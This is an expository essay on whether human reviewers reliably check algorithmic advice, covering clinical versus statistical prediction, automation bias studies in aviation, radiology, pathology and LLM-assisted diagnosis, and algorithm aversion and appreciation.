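# Human Reliability as a Check on Algorithmic Advice, and the Claim That Only Humans Can Judge What Is Better

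## Why a person is kept between the algorithm and the decision

A decision support system gives a prediction, a score or a recommendation to a person who then makes the final decision. A judge consults one before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial, a child welfare worker before choosing which families to investigate, and a caseworker in an employment office before assigning places on training courses. The reviewer is the person who receives the advice on a particular case. She may accept the algorithm's recommendation or make a different decision, which is called an override.

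A person is kept between the algorithm and the decision because of two beliefs. The first is that people will notice when the algorithm is wrong. The second is that, however well a machine predicts, deciding which outcome is better is a value judgement that people have to make. People tend to use the phrase "human in the loop" for both, although experiments can test the first belief, while most of the second can be settled only by argument.

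### A 30% risk, step by step

Suppose police arrest a man for burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home or in jail. A clerk enters his age, past convictions and missed court dates into a program. The program compares these entries with the records of earlier defendants and returns 30%, which means that about 30 in 100 past defendants with the same entries were arrested again before trial. It may also recommend "release" or "detain" by comparing the 30% with a cut-off that somebody chose beforehand. The judge considers the result along with whatever else she knows about the man, and decides.

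*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the same chain for job seekers: recorded features, a prediction, a recommended treatment, the treatment the caseworker actually applies, and the person's situation afterwards. The paper adds that the caseworker also sees things that were never entered into the program. These can improve her decision when the file lacks a relevant fact, or make it worse when they trigger a prejudice about race or gender.

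The 30% is a prediction that evidence can show to be wrong. A researcher could follow a thousand released defendants who scored 30% and count the new arrests. But the judge can't learn from that count whether 30% is high enough to jail someone. The American bail reform movement wants courts to rely on statistical risk instead of money bail, and in *Dangerous Defendants* Mayson asks the movement what risk of future crime, if any, justifies short-term detention. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, which she wrote with Megan Stevenson, finds "nothing approaching a consensus answer", because answering requires explicitly trading liberty against security.

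A little decision theory shows where the two parts join. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the standard calculation, which carries over to the judge's choice as follows. Let $q$ be the rate of new arrests among people with the same entries, and let $S(a,y)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$, with 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. The best action on average is the one with the smallest value of

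$$q\,S(a,1) + (1-q)\,S(a,0).$$

The data supply $q$ but not $S$. Suppose detention does harm $D$ whatever the man would have done and prevents any new offence, while release does no harm if he stays out of trouble and harm $H$ if he does not. Release then has an expected harm of $0.3H$, and detention is the better choice only if $D$ is smaller than that. Two judges who agree about the risk can therefore reach different decisions. A judge who thinks the likely crime twice as bad as the detention will release him, because $0.3 \times 2D = 0.6D$, which is less than $D$. A judge who thinks it five times as bad will detain him, because $0.3 \times 5D = 1.5D$, which is more than $D$.

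The same division applies when a surgeon's patient has a 30% chance of a serious complication, or a bank's loan applicant has a 30% chance of default. The bank's decision is the easiest because interest and losses are both measured in money, so a clerk can calculate the cut-off. Even then, someone has decided to judge loans by the bank's profit.

A reviewer can have two different reasons to override a recommendation to detain. She may think the risk score is wrong for this defendant, for example because his file contains somebody else's conviction, or she may accept the score but think the cut-off for detention is too low. A court record that shows only "recommended: detain; decision: release" does not distinguish these reasons. If the defendant is arrested again, a study that scores judges by later arrests will count the release as a misjudgment of risk in either case.

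### The reliability claim and the ends claim

The reliability claim is that reviewers will accept good advice and reject bad advice often enough to serve as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls it an "uninterrogated assumption" of the policies he surveys. He uses "oversight" narrowly to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. This does not include a public body's debate over whether a court should use the algorithm at all.

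The ends claim is that humans must set the goals and values that a decision serves. Some who hold it mean that humans ought to set them, and others mean that only humans can.

Governments have a practical reason for wanting both claims to be true. Green describes judges, police officers and social workers as having to treat everyone alike by following rules while also responding to each person's circumstances, where more of one means less of the other. Algorithms are meant to be accurate and consistent, but they make errors and cannot adapt to cases their rules don't cover. Keeping an official in the decision seems to offer both consistency and discretion, as well as someone to catch the errors. Green observes that policymakers who adopt this compromise appeal to rights and dignity far more often than to evidence that the official can do the job.

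Either claim could be true while the other is false. Imagine that a legislature, after a long public debate, sets the cut-off for detention at 50%, and that everybody agrees this was a matter for human beings to settle. The judges who apply the rule might still be bad at telling a mistaken score from a sound one. They might wave through the score that rests on another man's record and throw out a dozen that were correct. The ends claim would be untouched by this, and the judges would be useless as a safeguard. The example also brings out something that defenders of the human in the loop tend to pass over: if people can set the values in advance, the ends claim alone gives no reason to put a person in front of every case. Somebody who wants a reviewer there on grounds of value has to show that the question of value comes up afresh from one defendant to the next. (It may well do so.)

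If judges reliably spotted scores based on a mistaken identity or an out-of-date entry and left the other scores alone, the reliability claim would be true of them. It would be true even if a machine could weigh liberty against safety as wisely as any legislature and nobody objected to letting it do so.

A thought experiment by Tschiatschek and colleagues separates the two abilities in another way. A caseworker can foresee exactly which job seekers would find work after a training course. If the employment office only wants as many people as possible in work, she can simply set a threshold on their chances of finding it. But the office may also want to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications. If nobody has told her this, she will allocate the places wrongly even though all her predictions are correct.

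### Clinical against statistical prediction

The case for giving officials a number is older than the computer. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts for comparison. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes figures that the psychologist Paul Meehl later drew from the study. Two of the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76% for the count, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, compared with 69% for the count. They had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everybody.

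Another early study gave the experts an even greater advantage. In 1939 counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They had test scores, an eight-page personal form, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. For the women the two methods did equally well (correlations with actual grades of 0.69 and 0.70), and for the men the clerk did somewhat better (0.45 against 0.35). Meehl did not think the difference significant, but the counsellors' hours of extra work had not made their predictions any better than the clerk's.

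Meehl gathered such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). "Clinical" means a specialist's informal judgment, and "statistical" means a rule that a clerk could follow. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Grove and Meehl write in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing the result, since nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

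*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. In its main count, which Recht reports, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the studies, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%. A method counted as clearly better if it led by about ten percentage points, such as 60% correct against 50%. In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl used a slightly different measure and found the formula better in 64, the two level in 64, and the clinician better in 8.

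Several details in the 1996 paper make the result harder to explain away. The clinicians never had less information than the formula, and in most of the studies they had more. Experience and years of training made little difference. The researchers had hoped to find some area in which clinicians did reliably better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

Recht accepts the finding and thinks it less mysterious than it looks. It applies to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and the studies score people and formulas on their average over many cases. Under those conditions, the best forecast for any group of similar people depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, so a formula that estimates rates from past cases is close to the best method almost by definition. That seems right, but the studies bear only on $q$ and not on $S$.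 A formula can predict new arrests better than any judge without measuring how bad a night in jail is.

These studies also compare a formula alone with a person alone, whereas in decision support the person sees the formula's answer first. One of Meehl's studies came close to that situation. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students, and those who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was only of borderline significance. The weak counsellors improved with the formula's help and caught up with the good ones. Chris Snijders, a sociologist, built a model to predict how purchases of computer equipment would turn out. He likewise reports that purchasing managers who saw the model's prediction did better than managers without it but worse than the model, in a passage from a book by Andrew McAfee and Erik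 Brynjolfsson that Collins (2018) reproduces in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*.

### Humility and scepticism

The person who checks the algorithm is therefore often less accurate than the algorithm. She may still be a good checker, just as a proofreader may write worse than the author and still find the misprints, but she has to be able to pick out the cases the algorithm gets wrong. Suppose there are only two options, the algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the reviewer overrides 10 of its recommendations. If 6 of her overrides correct an error and 4 spoil a right answer, the number of right decisions rises to 82. If 4 correct an error and 6 spoil a right answer, it falls to 78. She improves the result only when more than half of her overrides are right.

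Meehl knew that people can sometimes correct a statistical prediction. In his best-known example, an actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but the clinician knows that Glotz has just broken his leg. Anyone would override the table. But a reviewer can feel just as sure about overriding a prediction when they have no such decisive fact.

Advice to reviewers usually recommends both humility and scepticism. Humility here means expecting to be wrong about as often as one is, and scepticism means requiring evidence before accepting advice. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict when an algorithm has a better record than the reviewer. Suppose a judge knows that her own forecasts are right 65 times in 100 and hears that the program's are right 75 times. Humility gives her a reason to defer to the program. But she may never have seen evidence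 that it works in her county or on this year's defendants, which gives her a sceptical reason not to defer. Since she must decide today, she would then have to rely on her own judgment, despite knowing how often it is wrong.

A reviewer has reason for both humility and scepticism. The 136 studies support humility. Scepticism is reasonable because populations change and formulas become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within years. Habitual deference becomes automation bias, in which the reviewer follows the automated cue instead of checking the evidence, while habitual doubt leads her to reject good advice.

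Meehl is sceptical of the reviewer too. He replies to the clinician who insists that a case is special, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different", and proposes counting how often such feelings have been right. McAfee and Brynjolfsson likewise want companies to track how overrides perform against the algorithm's own results. With such a record, a judge could be both humble and sceptical, because she could use the evidence to decide when to defer. The record is hard to compile in a bail court, because when the judge detains a man whom the program would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

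## Automation bias: what it is and how strong it is

Experimenters can compile the record of overrides that a bail court lacks, because they plant the wrong advice themselves and watch who follows it. Mosier and colleagues (1992) did this with pilots in a simulator. One engine caught fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other. The cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist, yet 75% of the pilots followed it. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the case to introduce automation bias. The 25% suggests that a good many pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated advice, so the automation accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

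### Errors of commission and omission

The pilots who followed the automated checklist made a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. A judge would make a commission error if she detained a man because of a score based on someone else's conviction. She would make an omission error if she released a man whose file describes a threat against a witness because the program, which doesn't read that part of the file, gave no warning.

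Automation bias, the habit behind such errors, includes assuming nothing is wrong when a system gives no warning, as well as following its advice. Mosier and colleagues described it in 1998 as using the system's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The habit causes no mistakes while the system is right, so a court with good software could be full of reviewers with this habit, and nobody would notice until the software failed.

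An error counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A judge who mistakenly detains the man because of the score shows the bias if the file contains two different dates of birth, but not if nothing in the file reveals the mix-up. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as within reach if a person with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory by making a proper effort. They exclude evidence that the workload or the design of the system puts beyond practical reach.

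Jovchevski and colleagues apply this test to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Human analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of the names. If the analysts had no time to check, the paper argues, the deaths that followed from errors resulted from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. That seems fair to the analysts, but it doesn't support the claim that human review is reliable, because a reviewer with a few seconds per case is no safeguard, whatever the failure is called.

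In this literature, complacency means that people detect fewer faults when a machine does a job than when they do it by hand. It overlaps with omission errors, but it concerns how people monitor a system, while automation bias also covers how they use its advice. Anchoring means that a person's judgment shifts toward a figure they saw early on. The figure can come from any source and can be correct.

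Trust is justified when people rely on a system only as far as its abilities warrant. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check. A high rate of agreement between reviewer and algorithm is therefore hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have stopped checking or the algorithm may usually be right.

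### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Separating the effect of an aid from ordinary inattention requires a comparison with people who do the same task without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

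Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when the needle of a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so it was clear that they should follow the gauges and the map whenever the aid disagreed with them.

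Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. (Skitka's text gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the averages were 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors out of six.

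The totals show what the aid did to the task as a whole.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The aid missed the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In Skitka and colleagues' study, students with the aid responded correctly to about five more of the 100 events than students without it, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong. The researchers write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

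The relevant comparison for the reliability claim is between the students using the aid and the aid alone. The aid's advice was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students got an average of 88.67 right. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but missed or mishandled about five of those on which it was correct. Their checking therefore added less than one correct response per hundred events. They were also operating a joystick, which may partly explain the result, but a caseworker or duty judge may be just as busy.

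On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain the result. Students who thought the aid often failed tended to make fewer errors, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more.

The participants in these two experiments were students, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in 1998. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that would have been there if the automation had been right. A reviewer who sincerely reports that she checked may therefore be reporting what she expected to see.

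### Attention, effort and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. People with several tasks take attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The review found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one, as the joystick did with the gauges in Skitka's experiment. It also concluded that automation bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and when it gives no confidence level for each case. Many recommendations to judges and caseworkers have both features.

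Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because a later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias among people who had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram or looking for cancer on a scan. Jovchevski and colleagues sort the remaining explanations into two groups, which are that people follow the cue because it takes less effort than checking, or that they trust the machine more than they should.

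There is evidence that both effort and trust matter. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but the relationship was weak. In their earlier experiment, where all the relevant information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted who would follow advice that the information contradicted. A possible explanation is that effort matters most when checking is laborious, and trust matters most when checking is easy. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) showed that trust can easily be misplaced. Most of their participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Participants trusted the aid more when the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes, even though they had learned that it had made twice as many errors as they had.

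The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, as evidence of automation bias, an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

Even people who look at the evidence may fail to take it in. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, students who received wrong advice made 33.3% more omission errors and 65.8% more commission errors than students who had no decision support. One reason was that they looked up less of the drug information that would have shown the advice was wrong. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people followed the automation even after opening enough information to see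 that it was wrong, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

The same paper notes that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias. Improving an algorithm therefore makes its reviewer worse at catching the errors that remain, which is a problem for anyone who relies on her as the final safeguard. The improvement can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If an algorithm errs in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches half, 5 errors get through. If a better algorithm errs in 2 and she catches neither, only 2 get through, even though her review no longer prevents any errors.

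### Right answers that bad advice overturns

A reviewer who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice might have given the same answer without it, as a quarter of the pilots with the traditional checklist did. Researchers therefore ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing her the advice. They count a negative consultation if she changes a right answer to match wrong advice, and a positive consultation if she changes a wrong answer to match right advice.

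Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) recommended this measure in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare. The review covered 74 papers and judged the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). In the medical experiments it collected, doctors accepted negative consultations at rates between 6% and 11%. Erroneous decision support makes a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely, according to the pooled estimate from this early research. This increase is relative, so if doctors without the system got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

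In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the measure with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real one that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

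One common genetic test requires at least 25% of the cells in a sample to be tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share. Suppose the true share is 15% and an expert first estimates 20%, which counts as correct. If she then sees an AI estimate of 35% and changes hers to 30%, that is a negative consultation. Among 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a wrong answer 29 times and abandoning a correct one 38 times (about 7% of all assisted estimates).

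The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must be higher than 7%, because the 560 cases include all those in which the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a right answer in those cases. If the AI had been wrong in, say, 100 of the cases that the experts first got right, the rate would be 38%.

The count may also be too high. Pathologists often disagree when estimating tumour cells by eye, and an expert might give a different answer two weeks later even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues had no second unassisted round to measure how often that happens, so some of the 38 changes could be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI.

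The AI's advice did improve the experts' estimates on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 each), but the experts' average error in those cases was larger with it (28 points, against 19 without). Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

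They also measured anchoring. Let $I$ be a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. The weight she gives the advice is

$$w = \frac{F-I}{A-I}.$$

An expert who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, rising from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Experiments on advice usually find that people move about 30% of the way towards the advice, so these experts relied on the AI more than people commonly rely on an adviser. However, moving halfway is roughly what a rational person would do with well-meant, independent advice, so it is not in itself a mistake. A better sign of bias is that the experts also moved towards bad advice, though less than they did towards good advice.

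### Wrong advice to radiologists and doctors

The effects are much larger when researchers look only at cases where the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

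*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

These drops are large, but they compare ratings made with wrong advice to ratings made with right advice. Right advice helps, so part of each drop comes from lacking that help. No one in the experiment read mammograms without a suggestion or recorded their own answer before seeing one. Most products in clinical use also don't behave like this adviser, which was right for ten cases and then wrong in three out of ten. The experiment does show that trained specialists, looking at the image itself, often gave a wrong rating when a supposed AI suggested one.

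More recent work studies language models, which can explain a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomized trial with ChatGPT-4o, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and recruited doctors already trained to use AI. Each doctor worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult the model's advice or ignore it. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

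According to a newsletter by Patel, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference is 11.6 points, but Patel reports 14, presumably after a statistical adjustment. The second group received wrong advice on only three of its six cases, so the average probably understates the effect of a wrong answer. If this group did as well as the first on the other three cases, it lost about 23 points on each case with wrong advice. The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower in the second group.

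These doctors had training, could choose whether to use the model, and had full authority to reject its advice, which are the conditions people usually recommend for good oversight. GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but that matters little here because the researchers chose the errors. Both groups had AI advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors with partly wrong advice do worse than doctors with none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, tested a remedy, again with errors planted in three of six cases.

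### Whether experience protects

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The pathology experiment showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Rosbach and colleagues sorted experts into four bands of experience and found that the weight they gave the AI's estimate fell by 0.06 with each higher band. An expert with more than 15 years of experience would therefore give the AI about 0.18 less weight than one with fewer than five. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) found that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a system disagreed with them.

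Pilots are the exception. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The kind of error may explain the conflict. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion can compare it with her own judgment, which is better after twenty years than after two. Omission errors occur when the system gives no warning, so people have no suggestion to disagree with and must look for problems while everything seems fine. After a long career with reliable automation, a pilot could well have learned that looking is a waste of time. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and most included few experts.

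A reviewer's confidence is of limited use as a warning sign of automation bias. The pathologists who were more confident in their unassisted estimates relied slightly less on the AI. But working with the AI made the group more confident, and those who were more confident when they could see its estimate tended to rely on it more.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows a cue without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person is aware of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Suppose two judges follow a score and detain a man whose record includes someone else's conviction. A judge who never opened the file shows the weak form, while one who noticed the two dates of birth in it shows the strong form.

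Jovchevski and colleagues attach different kinds of blame to weak and strong automation bias. They treat weak bias as negligence, because the judge ought to have checked, given her role, and she exposed someone to a harm she could have avoided. In strong bias she did check, but then treated the machine's judgment as more credible than her own because it came from the machine, which they call epistemic deference. They argue that this interferes with her autonomy, since she no longer acts on her own assessment, and that it breaches her duty to exercise human judgment where the stakes are high. A case from the 2003 Iraq War comes close to this. Operators of the American Patriot missile system noticed that some of its displays were incorrect but still complied when it classified friendly aircraft as threats, and three aircrew died.

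In practice the two are hard to tell apart. A computer log records that a judge opened the file, but not whether she took in the two dates. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the machine's cue too much weight or disregard what they have seen. Some deference has nothing to do with trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think risk assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives. A judge who follows a score to protect herself might be more to blame than one who believes in it.

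Sceptics doubt that strong automation bias exists. They argue that someone who follows the system despite seeing contrary evidence may lack confidence in her own judgment and have found the system reliable in the past, in which case deferring to it is rational. If so, the only true cases would be people who are sure the system is wrong and follow it anyway, and such people may be very rare.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its abilities warrant, however confident they feel. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. His lack of confidence doesn't excuse him, since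 he had a specific reason to distrust this score.

In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose earlier choices they had seen. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated recommended it. Advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference. Some people therefore set aside a firm judgment of their own, apparently because the advice was labelled as AI-generated.

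The pathology experiment, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as their clearest case of strong bias, is weaker evidence than they suggest. The experts had formed their correct judgments two weeks earlier, so any who had forgotten their first estimates were not knowingly overruling them.

Arithmetic also supports the sceptics. Assume there are two options, and that the judge who is right 65 times in 100 and the program that is right 75 times make independent errors. If she follows the program whenever they disagree, it will correct about 26 of her wrong answers in every 100 cases and overturn about 16 of her right ones. She would become more accurate, yet her rate of negative consultations would be more than double that of the pathologists. A count of right answers overturned therefore does not prove bias by itself. One also has to know whether the reviewer had a reason to think the program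 was wrong in that case, as the loan officer did.

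## Misplaced scepticism: overriding the wrong recommendations

A reviewer who never overrode the algorithm would do exactly as well as the algorithm. Real reviewers override it often and sometimes reject good advice, which is called underreliance. The same person can be prone to both underreliance and automation bias. For example, a judge may accept ten scores without opening the files and then reject a correct eleventh because the defendant reminds her of somebody.

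### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named it and proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who chooses a slow route dismisses the mistake, but he may stop using his satnav if it suggested the route.

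In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each former student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Most participants began with 15 practice students and, depending on their group, saw how far off their own forecasts were, how far off the model's were, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

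The model was the better choice in every group. Its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

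Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The researchers had introduced it as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, and it then missed by 23 percentiles on average. But people who could compare the model's forecasts with their own missed by about 27, so preferring their own forecasts was a mistake. A gap of four percentiles is easy to overlook in 15 tries. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore also asked people to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were about twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

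Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was among the least likely to bet on it. The result is slightly less uniform than the abstract suggests, because among people who had seen the model do better, the effect was not significant in the smaller of the two airline experiments, though it was in the larger repeat.

In most of these experiments, participants made one choice that covered a whole batch of forecasts. That is more like a court deciding whether to adopt a program than a judge deciding whether to follow it for one defendant. The experiments show that people can turn against a good algorithm, but not which recommendations they would reject if they considered each one separately.

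### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm than when the same advice appears to come from people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

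The researchers measured the weight that people gave the advice, as in the pathology experiment.

| Task | Weight given to an algorithm | Weight given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Estimating by eye, with details of how the advice was produced | 0.34 | 0.24 |

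Logg and colleagues described the romance experiment to 119 researchers, most recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict its outcome. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 12 points less.

In the last experiment in the table, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. Moving halfway towards the advice (a weight of 0.5) is about right for one other person's guess, but the weight for the average of 314 guesses should be close to 1, because the participant's own guess adds almost nothing to it. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34, which was more than they gave the human adviser, but they underrelied on the algorithm by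 a wider margin than on the person.

### How both can be true

Neither Logg's participants nor Dietvorst's control groups saw the algorithm make a mistake. The control groups preferred the model or were about evenly split, so the two sets of experiments are consistent about what people do before they have seen an algorithm's results. Aversion also depends on the size of the errors people see. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that it disappears as the AI's error in the feedback gets smaller, or as the human forecaster's gets larger.

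People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is competing with. Logg and colleagues took the airline task from Dietvorst's experiments and asked 403 people, none of whom had seen any results, whether the algorithm's estimate or a person's should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. People rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.76 out of 5, in their own estimate at 2.86, and in another participant's at 2.53. The gap between the last two figures is overconfidence, since participants can't, on average, be more accurate than the average participant.

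A reviewer always faces the same choice as the people who chose between the algorithm and themselves. A judge who overrides a score replaces it with her own judgment, the alternative that people are most inclined to favour.

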